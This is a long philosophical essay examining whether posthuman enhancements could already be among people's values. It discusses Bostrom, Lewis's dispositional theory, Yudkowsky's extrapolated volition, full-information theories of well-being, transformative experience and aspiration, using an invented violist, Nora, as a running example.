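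History gives them some support. Slave-owning societies often thought well of themselves, and a future society could be just as wrong about something equally serious. But they measure futures against the best one people could realistically achieve. If that future were worth a million times as much as the present world, a future with only 1% of its value would still be worth ten thousand times as much as the present. Their argument can support the claim that a pleasant future would waste most of its potential, but not Yudkowsky's claim that it would contain almost nothing of worth.

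Even the weaker conclusion gives people a reason not to all change their emotions in the same way. If one community in a thousand deletes jealousy and discovers that it lost something important as well, the other 999 still have what was lost and can warn everyone else. The Super Happy People's compromise would leave no community that still had it.

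## The argument that posthuman values are already our values

It is hard to see why anyone should want to feel an emotion that no human brain can produce, since nobody knows what it would be like, whereas people who delete jealousy have at least felt it. Bostrom (2003) answers in *Transhumanist Values* that something can already be valuable to people who don't want it and couldn't yet appreciate it. He relies on a theory of value by the American philosopher David Lewis.

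### Lewis's theory

Lewis presented the theory in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), a symposium with two other philosophers. The three had discussed the subject at length but still disagreed. A dispositional theory explains value by how people would respond to something under suitable conditions, and that response may differ from their current one.

Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (reprinted 1999) starts from the rough idea that values are what we are disposed to value. Nolan's *What Would Lewis Do?* (2021) explains that, for Lewis, valuing something means desiring to desire it. In this sense, a man who is bored by opera but wishes he loved it values opera, and a smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes she didn't doesn't value smoking.

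Lewis's suitable conditions are "full imaginative acquaintance", a phrase quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*. It means roughly a vivid and complete grasp of what it would be like to have the thing. Different goods may need different feats of imagination, and it may be impossible to imagine several properly at once. For example, someone who has fully imagined a hermit's solitude may have to put it out of mind to imagine life in a large, noisy family.

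Something is a value for us if and only if we would be disposed to desire to desire it under full imaginative acquaintance with it. This makes value depend on our attitudes, but people can still be wrong about what is valuable, because they may have imagined it badly or not at all.

### What Bostrom adds

Bostrom's argument requires that we can be wrong about what we value. He suggests that some of the goods of posthuman life are things we would want to want if we knew them properly. We don't want them now because we can't think clearly enough and lack the faculties to take them in. But we already have the disposition, just as a glass is fragile before anybody drops it. So these goods could be our values today, and people who explore posthuman life wouldn't have to give up the values they have.

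This gives Bostrom a reply to Williams, who said that the elixir must offer some hope for the desires a person has now. Bostrom can answer that a present disposition is enough. That condition is much easier to meet and may be too easy, since people are disposed to want all sorts of things after a large enough change.

Bostrom's paraphrase also goes beyond Lewis's wording, as does the similar formula he gives as an example of a dispositional theory in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008).

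| | Whose dispositions count | Under what conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Ours | Full imaginative acquaintance |
| Bostrom, 2003 | Yours | Perfect acquaintance, with the clearest possible thinking and deliberation |
| Bostrom, 2008 | The individual's | Perfect rationality, information and acquaintance |

The change to *perfect* acquaintance matters most. Lewis had in mind the fullest imaginative acquaintance that is humanly possible. If a good is beyond anything a human could imagine, no human can put it to Lewis's test, so his theory gives no support to the claim that it is already a value for us. Bostrom gets his result by supposing that the person has faculties humans lack. His version may be the better theory, but then the person might want the good only because of her new faculties. (David Sobel and Connie Rosati, whose objections Murphy (1999) summarises, raise wider doubts about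 whether idealised desires have any authority over actual people.)

Bostrom's change from "we" to "you" also has a drawback. Nolan notes that the scope of Lewis's "we" depends on how widely people share the relevant dispositions, and that in the extreme case it may include only the speaker. Egan, in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (2012), treats this failure to converge as a recurring problem for dispositional theories. Bostrom avoids it by considering one person at a time, but then posthuman music might be a value for you and not for your neighbour. That result is consistent with his 2008 claim, which is only that most people could benefit from *some* posthuman way of living.

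Some philosophers reject Lewis's theory altogether. Lewis thought that values couldn't differ from what we are disposed to value. Svavarsdóttir, in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value* (2020), gives the example of someone who cares about having spotless surroundings but doubts that this has great value. She concludes that Lewis hasn't shown that his theory describes our ordinary concept of value, though it might still be a useful replacement for that concept.

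Even if Lewis is right, Bostrom's 2003 argument shows only that we might want posthuman goods if we knew them well. We might instead be appalled by them. Bostrom's 2008 paper offers evidence about which is more likely.

### The 2008 argument in steps

The 2008 paper sets aside whether anybody could create posthumans, what it would cost and what it would do to society. Bostrom asks whether a posthuman life could be very good, and separately whether becoming posthuman could be good for us, which also involves personal identity and ways of life. His case for the goodness of posthuman lives goes roughly like this:

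1. People already want to stay healthy, understand more and feel better, and they spend heavily on all three.
2. Those who have more of a capacity seem to want further gains at least as much as those who have less.
3. They are also better judges of what a further gain is worth.
4. Further gains are therefore probably good in themselves, at least up to the present human limit.
5. It would be odd if their value stopped exactly at that limit.
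6. So there is reason to think that posthuman levels of these capacities would be very good to have.

Bostrom illustrates the argument with a person who improves gradually. Her knee stops hurting and she can concentrate better. She plays the saxophone in a jazz band and works on a novel instead of watching four hours of television a day. By her 170th birthday, she is listening to music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak.

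Bostrom says her life gets better "by any reasonable criteria" in the early stages. She also gives up weekends in the pub talking about football with her old friends, and finds new friends who discuss weightier things. Somebody who likes the pub might not call that an improvement. Bostrom wants to extend values people already hold, but the values in this example are mostly those of people who already prefer Proust to football.

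### How long people want to live

The evidence is best for health. People buy cars with airbags, go to the doctor and demand higher pay for dangerous work. Economists use such choices to estimate what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $700 for a one-in-10,000 risk of death, they together accept $7 million for one expected death. Bostrom cites a median estimate of about $7 million for American workers in their prime.

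These workers clearly want to reach old age. Their choices are much weaker evidence of whether they want to reach 300, because dying at work would mostly deprive them of the rest of an ordinary lifespan.

When asked how long they want to live, many people say between 85 and 90 years. In a 2005 American poll that Bostrom cites, only 27% wanted to reach 100 or more. But 64% said yes when asked whether living to 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and avoiding tobacco, alcohol and stress. This is strange, because the restrictions should make a long life less appealing. Bostrom suggests that the second question sounded like a practical choice, while the first invited people to give a socially approved answer about accepting death.

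A simpler explanation is that people may have pictured a healthier centenarian when answering the second question. The first question told them to answer according to their own expectations of old age, which for many would include illness, while the second described a healthy way of life. This also supports Bostrom's argument, since he is asking about extra years in good health, but it means that the gap between 27% and 64% needn't reflect hypocrisy.

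A later survey found less enthusiasm for much longer lives. When the Pew Research Center asked American adults in 2013 about treatments that would let people live to at least 120, 38% said they would want them and 56% said they wouldn't. Yet 68% thought most other people would want them. This fits Bostrom's suspicion that people hide the wish for a longer life, although respondents may just think others are greedier than they are.

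Bostrom puts more weight on people who are already old. In one study, researchers asked 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 whether they would accept a shorter life in exchange for excellent health. About 41% wouldn't give up any time, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. The people who answered on the patients' behalf expected them to give up much more.

These patients were ill and still wanted nearly all the time they had left, which is good evidence against some young people's assumption that life at 90 isn't worth much. It is weaker evidence about very long lives, because the patients were weighing only months of life and, as Bostrom says in a footnote, an irrational fear of death could distort the judgement of people close to it. Williams could also accept all these figures, because nobody in the study had lived long enough to run out of things to care about.

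Satisfaction with life also seems to last into old age. In a survey of 60,000 adults in 40 countries, people in their eighties were slightly more satisfied than people in their twenties, though they reported fewer pleasant feelings. A study of people aged 70 to 103 suggests that poor health explains the decline in pleasant feelings better than age does.

### Are the most able people the best judges?

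John Stuart Mill thought that people who had experienced two pleasures should judge between them. Bostrom's argument about old age uses the same reasoning, since only the ninety-year-old has been both twenty and ninety. He compares old age with paralysis. Many able-bodied people think they would rather die than be paraplegic, but most people who have become paraplegic find their lives worth living.

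Mill's test works less well for intelligence or musical talent, because a gifted musician has usually never been unmusical. Bostrom has only anecdotes and his own observation to support his claim that talented people want to improve further at least as much as others do. He realises that fame and money might explain their eagerness, so he imagines people in solitary confinement for life with books, paints and musical instruments. He guesses that the most gifted would still work at least as hard at their art as the others.

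He contrasts ability with money. A hundred dollars means far less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but a further gain in ability doesn't seem to mean less to people who already have more of it. He is inconsistent about whether the benefit of each extra gain grows, shrinks or stays the same at higher levels. In a footnote he says this is hard to determine, but later in the paper he says the benefit appears to grow for many mental faculties.

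Bostrom also points out a selection problem, which is that people may become good at something because they wanted it unusually badly to begin with. Suppose 1,000 equally talented people learn the piano, and 200 of them are keen to play really well. If 150 of the keen ones and 50 of the others practise until they are good, then 75% of the good players are keen, compared with about 6% of everyone else. Someone comparing the two groups might conclude that ability makes people want more ability, even though nobody's wishes changed.

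Researchers could partly avoid this problem by studying people who gain an ability without seeking it, and asking about their wishes before and afterwards. Reaching old age is close to such a case, since people don't live to 90 mainly by wanting to, although those who have lost the will to live may die sooner. This is another reason Bostrom's argument is stronger for health than for cognition.

### Beyond the human limit

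The limits of human ability depend on accidents such as the size of a baby's head at birth, so Bostrom is right that it would be a strange coincidence if further gains became worthless at exactly those limits. But the value of further gains could shrink gradually, or peak beyond the limits and then fall. Here are three invented patterns, each scaled so that a person at the present limit gets 100 units of value.

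| Capacity (human limit = 100) | Steady gains | Levelling off | Peak, then decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 67 | 58 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 200 | 133 | 133 |
| 400 | 400 | 160 | 0 |

Under all three patterns, everyone within the human range, including the most able person alive, would be right to want more. So even perfect judges of small gains couldn't tell from experience which pattern held. This matters because Bostrom defines a posthuman capacity as one that *greatly* exceeds the human maximum, and his argument best supports going a little way past it.

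Having more of a capacity could plausibly make a person's life worse. Bostrom says it isn't obvious how much people should forget, and somebody who remembered every insult perfectly might find it hard to stay married. The worry is smaller for healthy lifespan, because a person able to live for 1,000 years can still choose to stop at 80, but somebody who has become far more intelligent can't so easily go back to enjoying noughts and crosses.

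Emotion is the hardest capacity to extrapolate. Bostrom admits that it is hard even to define an emotional improvement, and that humans as they are might become manic if they got much happier. He thinks there may also be valuable emotions that we lack the brain circuits to feel. He compares us to young children, who can't understand why adults make so much fuss about romantic love. But children can ask adults about love and have good reason to expect to feel it themselves one day, whereas there are no posthumans yet for us to ask.

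### The larger space of possible lives

Bostrom has another argument, which doesn't need expert judges. He compares the ways of living open to someone with human capacities to those open to someone with posthuman capacities. The posthuman set is enormously larger, because a posthuman could have more kinds of thoughts and feelings and fit more into a life. He sees no reason to assume that the human set already contains all the best lives.

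He tells a story about a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage who lives on the mountainside comes down and reports that he has seen plains, lakes, forests and the sea from the ridge. It would be reasonable to think that such a vast area contains valuable resources, even before anyone has explored it.

It would also be reasonable to think that a larger set of possible lives contains worse ones. Suppose each possible life has a random score, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among 1,000 lives, the best will typically score about 3.2 and the worst about −3.2. Among a million, the best will score about 4.9 and the worst about −4.9, but the average is still 0. The larger set therefore adds about 1.6 to the score of somebody who can recognise and reach the best life, but on average it adds nothing for somebody who picks at random.

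This doesn't refute Bostrom, who says plainly that some posthuman lives would be wretched and claims only that others would be very good. But it does mean that the size of the set isn't enough reason for anyone to leave the human part of it. They would also need a way to tell the good lives from the bad ones.

The tribe has such a way, because its members already know what they would do with timber and fresh water, and they can send scouts who will come home and describe what they found. A posthuman scout might have changed so much that the people at home couldn't understand the report, or would have no reason to share the scout's enthusiasm. In 2003 Bostrom recommended exploring carefully and in small steps, so that people could learn more about their choices as they went. That seems right, and small steps also keep each scout similar enough to the others to be understood.

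### Why the argument is defeasible

Bostrom calls his argument defeasible, meaning that it gives a good reason for its conclusion but new information could overturn it. People can desire something that isn't desirable. Even the best available judges, the oldest and cleverest people alive, aren't perfectly rational or well informed, and none of them knows what being posthuman is like. They can be mistaken, and they might change their minds if they learned more.

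He says a critic might defeat it by showing, for instance, that very old people who want another healthy year are reasoning mistakenly, so that their wish is no longer much evidence. He also invites readers to ask whether they would like more health, understanding and enjoyment, and whether these would help them achieve whatever their own theory of value recommends. But a reader who answers yes is still thinking about improvements she can picture.

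### Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky also tried to work out what people would want if they knew better, and he paid more attention to how far anyone should trust the answer. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a goal for a superintelligent AI, but most of its examples are about ordinary people.

In the simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred has *decided* on box A, but that his *volition* is for box B. Anyone who knows where the diamond is and hands him box A isn't helping him.

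Yudkowsky extends this to what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The part about being the people we wish we were is close to Lewis's desire to desire. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is dangerous. His real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

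He describes three things that can go wrong with such reasoning. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred might just as easily come to want either of two things. *Muddle* is inconsistency, as when Fred would turn down a banana if he had one but complain if he didn't. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present Fred. At a short distance he would readily agree with it, at a medium distance he would need a lot of education and argument, and at a long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

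Bostrom's posthuman goods are at very different distances. Most people would readily see the point of another fifty healthy years. An emotion that no human can imagine is distant by definition, and Yudkowsky would give it much less weight. In his example, our unimaginably distant future selves have an 80% chance of placing a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He doesn't think this justifies filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

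This is a sensible way to treat Bostrom's argument as well. If goods we can't understand might turn out to be our values, we have a reason to keep open the possibility of reaching them, but only a weak reason to remake ourselves in pursuit of them. People who explored in small steps could get closer to these goods, and their reason to remake themselves would get stronger as they understood more.

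Yudkowsky also has an answer for cases where people's extrapolated wishes don't converge. His AI would act only where those wishes agree strongly enough, and would leave other matters open. It would weigh how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he later described the idea as superposing the conclusions that the whole human species might reach on reflection.

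He is much stricter about what people may do to one another. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept that, because humans are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. By this standard, an enthusiast should not tell a reluctant neighbour that she really wants to be posthuman.

### The pill that makes a peaceful person want to kill

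Yudkowsky's rule about distant selves doesn't settle whose approval counts. In one of his best-known examples, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die and can see that he would kill them if he took it. Knowing that he would be glad afterwards doesn't persuade him.

Yudkowsky holds that people should judge such a change by the values they have now, even if their later selves would use a different standard. Their current opinions can still be wrong. Fred, for example, can be mistaken about the box, and even about whether to kill Steve, because more knowledge and reflection would lead him to a better answer by standards he already accepts, whereas the pill doesn't correct any mistake of Gandhi's.

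Lewis had a similar worry. He denied his theory implied that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but added that "it comes too close for comfort". If the standard is how people are disposed before they take the pill, killing doesn't become good when the pill makes them want it. But it is still unsettling for the standard to depend on how people happen to be.

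Some enhancements are like opening the right box. A person with a better ear for music can hear structure that was always there, and she may have wanted to understand music better before she changed. A completely new emotion is harder to classify. She might love it because she has discovered something good, or because her new brain circuits make her love whatever triggers them. In either case she would tell everyone else, as Peer might about table legs, that they didn't know what they were missing.

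Small steps don't remove this difficulty. In a 2012 post, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, imagined someone offering Gandhi a million dollars for each pill he takes that makes him slightly more willing to murder. Gandhi might take the first one, since he could do a lot of good with the money and would still be almost entirely peaceful. But he would then be a little less opposed to murder when he considered the next pill, and after enough pills he could become a killer even though he agreed to every step.

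Bostrom's judges could lead people along in the same way. Each slightly enhanced person recommends the next enhancement, but the recommender has changed a little every time. Gandhi's best protection is to look at the whole series before he starts and commit to a stopping point. Somebody considering enhancements could do the same for the stages she can picture. If she can't picture the later ones, she could insist on pausing whenever unenhanced people can no longer follow the reasons for going on.

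## Whether a desire stays the same desire once it is idealised

Someone who pauses her idealisation when the reasons become hard to follow may wonder whether the later desires would still be hers. Suppose a violist called Nora plays string quartets with three friends every Thursday and would give up almost anything else first. After several centuries of enhancement, her successor can take in a symphony at a glance and finds all human music about as interesting as noughts and crosses. The successor loves an art that no human can perceive and believes it is what Nora wanted all along, though this belief may reflect only the successor's own tastes.

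Proving that the successor is the same person as Nora wouldn't settle whether the desire is the same. A person's desires can change completely within an ordinary life. A man who craved a motorbike at twenty and no longer cares about it at sixty has lost the desire without discovering what it was really for.

### What could survive the change

The object of Nora's desire is playing quartets with these three friends. Her reason for wanting this is that she loves listening closely to people she knows well and making something with them that none of them could make alone. The desire also has a felt character, the absorption and warmth of a good Thursday evening. A successor could keep any one of these three features and lose the other two.

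| What the successor does | Object | Reason | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still plays Schubert with the old friends, but only to be kind | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| Makes a new art with other enhanced minds, who listen and respond to one another | Lost | Kept | Perhaps lost |
| Sorts prime numbers alone and gets the old Thursday glow | Lost | Lost | Kept |

The number-sorter has the weakest claim to be doing what Nora wanted, since Peer could have given himself the same glow for carving table legs. The kind successor does exactly what Nora wanted to do, but her friends would probably be hurt to learn why she came. Nora's reason looks like the best candidate for what must stay the same, because it explains why she wanted the object and why the feeling made sense. On that view, Yudkowsky's plan to attach old emotions to new objects preserves a desire only if the new object gives the person something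 like her old reason for the emotion.

However, we can describe Nora's reason in many ways. If it is to make music with Ilse, Tom and Ravi, it can't last after they die. If it is to make something difficult with people she loves, the successor's new art may qualify. If it is to take part in complex cooperation, she could satisfy it by managing a container port. A vague enough description would let almost any successor claim to have kept the desire. We can test a description by asking whether Nora would feel a loss if she got only what it mentions. Under the two broader descriptions, she would certainly miss Ilse.

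### Objections to full information

Nora's reactions may rest on ignorance, so full-information theories rely on what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how these theories developed. They first required information, because wanting a drug doesn't make it good for someone who is unaware of its long-term effects. They then required intelligence, because information is useless to someone who can't understand it. Finally, they required experience of all the lives open to her, because even an intelligent person may not know how a film will affect her until she has seen it.

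Each repair makes the informed self less like the person it was meant to represent. In Shemmer's example, an uneducated labourer's informed self has learned to love proving theorems. That self's wish to work on a hard problem is poor evidence of what would make the labourer's life go well.

Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and ideally vivid exposure to the relevant information. Velleman (1988) objected that the same facts can be presented in many forms, and that what a person ends up wanting may depend on the form. Nora could learn about her successor's life from a table of abilities, a film, or a novel narrated by one of the friends left behind. All three might be accurate and still leave her wanting different things. Showing her all three wouldn't remove the problem, because somebody would have to choose the order and the emphasis. A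 defender of Brandt's test could count only the desires that survive every accurate presentation, but there might not be many of those.

Comparing Nora's life with her successor's also seems to require a judge who knows what it is like to live each one. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that the whole approach is unworkable, partly because no single viewpoint could hold all that knowledge. According to *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong summary of his paper, he considers a judge who lives the lives one after another and a judge who forgets each life before starting the next.

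If the judge lives the two lives one after the other and starts with the successor's, she can't then experience Thursday evenings as Nora does, because she has heard something better and Nora hasn't. Making her forget the first life avoids this, but she must eventually get all her memories back to compare the two. In a LessWrong essay applying Sobel's objections to extrapolated volition, crazy88 and a co-author explain why Sobel thinks this fails too. Suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like living it, and the process might drive the judge mad. She will also change over time, so her verdict may depend on when she is asked.

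Sobel also worries that a judge accustomed to near-perfection might view an ordinary human life as we would view our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead. The worry fits Nora's case well, since her successor might pity her on a Thursday evening when she is having a wonderful time.

### Can a rough comparison be enough?

Some replies to Sobel accept a less than perfect judge. *Against utilitarianism* points out that his argument requires a judge who never makes a mistake. It describes a 2006 thesis by Stephen Campbell, who would compare lives in pairs and settle for a roughly accurate ranking, since people can't even compare ice cream flavours perfectly. Anton Tupa argued in another 2006 thesis that a judge could assess a life from facts about it, without adopting the point of view of the person living it. One commenter added that some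 pairs of lives may have no definite ranking, just as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

These replies work well for comparing similar lives. Nora can choose sensibly between the viola and the cello without fully experiencing both. The replies are much less helpful for comparing her with her successor, because even a rough comparison requires a standard, and the two women disagree about what it should be.

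crazy88 and the co-author suggest replacing the single judge with a parliament, an idea they take from Bostrom. A computer would simulate many versions of Nora, developed from different starting times and along different paths, and a selection of them would vote and bargain. No member would need to know every life. But the authors concede that the members may therefore misjudge parts of their own lives, and that if most paths lead to madness, a random selection could produce "a vote by the mad". Sane successors raise a similar problem. If nine paths in ten lead to people who find human music trivial, a random parliament will probably vote against the quartet, and an equal number of seats for each side would give a different result. The authors only want a good enough estimate of what Nora values, so they can tolerate some error, but the choice of members still needs a justification.

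Murphy quotes Sobel's deeper suspicion that the limitations idealising theories remove help shape how people value things at all. Nora loves getting through a difficult passage with her quartet partly because four people with ordinary hands and ears might easily have failed. A judge without those limits could know this about her and still find nothing to admire in the performance.

### Why listen to the informed self?

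Even if a fully informed Nora is possible, the actual Nora may not care what her informed self wants. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues that what is good for a person has to connect with what she cares about. Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, gives the example of someone who freely tells her friends their faults. Her informed self needs empathy to understand how this hurts them. If she has no empathy, that self's wishes may move her no more than an imaginary chocolate-lover's would move someone who hates chocolate.

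Rosati also doubts that the adviser could have a personality of her own. Fully appreciating a life of sympathy for others and a life of wilful insensitivity takes two different kinds of person. Someone adaptable enough to appreciate both might have no settled character on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that she is impossible. He also notes that the objections apply only to *full* information. Rosati might accept the theory if Nora's adviser knew everything Nora is capable of knowing.

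This limit on the adviser would leave out posthuman goods, as Lewis's limit on imagination did. Nora's adviser could tell her that she is about to damage her wrist, or that she would love a composer she has never heard, but not that she would love an art that humans cannot perceive.

Rosati also objects that the theory identifies a person with her present motives, even though people ask what kind of person to be. Nora may dislike her impatience in rehearsals and want to become more generous. Beaulieu replies in a 1997 thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, that such ideals are part of a person's motives. That seems right, and it allows a great deal of change to count as Nora's own. But it covers the successor only if Nora has an ideal that the successor fulfils.

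Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, acknowledges that these theories are attractive partly because they tie a person's good to her own motives. Without that tie, she could reasonably ask why she should care about her own good. Loeb nevertheless largely agrees with Sobel, and adds that learning enough might take several lifetimes and that the verdict might change as new facts came in. If only the science of Nora's own day counted, what is good for her would depend on the date. *Against utilitarianism* answers that the limits of human psychology aren't laws of physics, so a powerful enough mind could learn all the facts. That may be so, but a judge with such a mind would be even less like Nora.

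David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone should idealise desires. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, so the watch can be wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no error to correct. Likewise, if a person's desires make things good for her, it is unclear what improving them would achieve.

Although Sobel had attacked full-information theories, he defends idealising in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). He answers Enoch that information lets people's desires respond to what the options are really like. Someone who wants to find her favourite ice cream should cleanse her palate between flavours and try them in different orders. She may also lack a desire for pineapple only because she has never tasted it. None of this assumes that there is a correct flavour to like.

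Sobel's example suggests a useful limit on idealisation. Cleansing Nora's palate helps her find out what she likes, but replacing her tongue gives her new likes. A composer she would love with her present ears is like the pineapple. Her successor's art requires capacities Nora lacks, so the successor's enjoyment of it can't by itself show what Nora was missing.

### Railton's adviser

In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what her informed and rational self would want *her* to want when considering her actual situation. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A better-informed Lonnie who isn't dehydrated doesn't need a drink, but he would want the real Lonnie to want clear fluids. crazy88 and the co-author give the everyday example of someone who should look up film times, although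 her informed self already knows them.

This is a big improvement for Nora. Her successor may find Schubert boring and still want Nora to keep playing him, much as an adult can be glad that a child loves a picture book. It also weakens Rosati's objection, since the adviser doesn't have to share Nora's tastes to give her good advice.

But the successor needs some standard for deciding what to want for Nora. Shemmer notes that a man who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often may be thinking only of himself. If the successor wants leisure for herself and hard labour for Nora, it would be perverse to conclude that hard labour is good for Nora. The obvious fix is to require the successor to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory was trying to define.

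Shemmer tries a requirement that avoids this circle. The adviser may recommend only what she could in principle justify to Nora, or at least to somebody Nora has good reason to trust. His example is an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. It would be unreasonable for the actual person, from his own position, to convert too, so the informed self can't reasonably want him to. If Nora's successor came to love her new art through a change that the facts likewise permitted but didn't require, she couldn't recommend it to Nora merely because she loves it.

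Shemmer thinks his own repair leaves out part of what people ordinarily mean by well-being. Something might be good for Nora even though nobody could ever explain why to anyone she trusts. If so, Bostrom's unimaginable goods might be good for her, but she couldn't tell them from a convert's enthusiasms.

Railton's model also works best when the actual person stays roughly as she is. Nora can use it to decide whether to rest her wrist or learn the cello. But when Nora asks whether to become the successor, the adviser is recommending her own way of life, and her affection for Nora doesn't make her impartial.

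### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people face a version of this problem whenever a choice will change what they care about. Her *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns experiences that teach people something they couldn't have known beforehand and also change the standards by which they judge the result. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted, and they say that it is wonderful and that a mere human can't understand what it is like.

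People usually decide by estimating how good each outcome would be and how likely it is, but you can't estimate how good vampire life would feel, because you can't imagine it. The vampires' satisfaction isn't a safe guide either, since becoming a vampire may be what makes people like being one. If you would hate the idea now but love it later, you also have to decide which preferences to use. Paul suggests that people can instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. Wanting to find out may be a good reason to have a child or emigrate, but it can't be enough on its own, because Nora might be equally curious about what it is like to enjoy cruelty.

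People make such choices all the time. Blackford's *Destiny and Desire* (*Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, 2021) mentions becoming a parent, a doctor, a soldier and an expert on classical music. In each case the person can watch others who have already made the choice, so she has an idea of which values she may lose, though she will get some things wrong.

Radical enhancement is an extreme case. Blackford calls it "doubly unknown" because it would transform the person, and no one has ever observed such a transformation. Even if somebody went first, Nora might not understand their account of it, just as the people in Bostrom's valley might not understand a posthuman scout.

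The philosopher Nicholas Agar treats this as a reason to reject radical enhancement. He accepts moderate improvements, up to about the best that humans can now achieve, but fears that larger ones would make people stop valuing experiences that they now rightly value. Nora's successor is an example of the change he fears. Yet Agar's argument shows only that Nora would lose something by her present standards, and she would have to weigh that loss against whatever she might gain.

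### Giving every self a vote

Richard Pettigrew offers a way to do the weighing. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he treats such a decision as if it belonged to a group made up of a person's past, present and future selves. Each self scores each outcome, the person gives each self a weight, and she picks the option with the highest weighted total:

total = (past weight × past score) + (present weight × present score) + (future weight × future score).

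Here is an invented version of Nora's choice, with scores out of 10. Her future self is human if she declines enhancement and is the successor if she accepts.

| | Decline | Accept | Cautious weights | Future-minded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past self | 8 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Present self | 7 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Future self | 7 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With the cautious weights, declining scores 7.2 and accepting scores 5.4. With the future-minded weights, declining scores 7.1 and accepting scores 7.4, so changing only the weights reverses the answer.

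Pettigrew leaves people some freedom to set the weights. He thinks past selves can earn some weight through the sacrifices they made, and that people may reasonably give more weight to selves they have more in common with. That would favour caution here, because the successor has so little in common with Nora.

The method also needs a common scale for all the selves, which is hard to find even for one person at different ages. If the successor's joy amounted to 1,000 on Nora's scale, a weight of 1% would contribute 10 points, enough to decide the matter by itself. Long lives cause a similar difficulty. If each year of the successor's life counted a thousandth as much as one of Nora's present years, 10,000 such years would outweigh the present year by ten to one. Pettigrew's method makes the disagreement between the selves precise, but before Nora can use it, she has to judge how much the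 successor is still *her* concern.

### Learning to want something

Nora didn't always love quartets. At twenty she joined because she was lonely and liked one of the cellists, and she found late Beethoven baffling. But she suspected there was something in it, and she kept listening until she could hear it.

The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this kind of change aspiration. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes people who work to acquire a value they don't yet properly grasp. A student on a music course may promise herself chocolate for staying awake through a symphony, while hoping to become someone who needs no chocolate. Callard says the student's reason has two sides, the reward she already understands and the value of music, which she understands only dimly. The student knows her present reason is inadequate and expects her later self to understand it better.

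If Callard is right, a later self can have authority over an earlier one without sharing all her desires. The young Nora was *trying* to hear what the older Nora hears, so she could count success as progress. Callard's view is a serious alternative to Williams's demand that a future life offer something to the desires a person has now, because a half-formed desire may be enough.

Aspiration can go wrong. A recruit to a cult may also sense something dimly, work hard at it and thank her teachers afterwards. But Nora could check her progress along the way. She could compare performances, argue with her friends about them and give up on a composer whose music turned out to be empty. An operation that made her adore late Beethoven overnight would have given her the same taste without any chance to make these checks.

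Blackford uses Callard's distinction between aspiration and adventure to describe radical enhancement. A medical student aspires to be a doctor and has real doctors to imitate. A young American who sets off for Europe to "find herself" is having an adventure, because she has no particular result in mind. Blackford thinks radical enhancement could only be a risky adventure for the first people to try it. It could become an aspiration for later people if they knew others who had already changed.

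### When the idealised selves disagree

In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes his doubts about grounding value in idealised attitudes, a view he had leaned towards. He imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its favourite world, in which light bounces between tiny mirror-like machines. It says the result is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that it can't explain the appeal any further. Carlsmith could create this world or one full of happy puppies, and the being tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

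By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree with the being if he went through the process that produced it. But many processes can change people's values, including brainwashing. He imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods, would turn him into an egoist. Reading it might show him a better way to live, or it might corrupt him. He can't settle which by learning more facts, because both descriptions fit the same facts.

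The order of events may also matter. Someone who reads the Stoics before falling in love may end up with different values from someone who falls in love first, even if both eventually have the same experiences. Nora's successor might despise human music because she learned mathematics first, while a successor who began with a better ear might still adore it.

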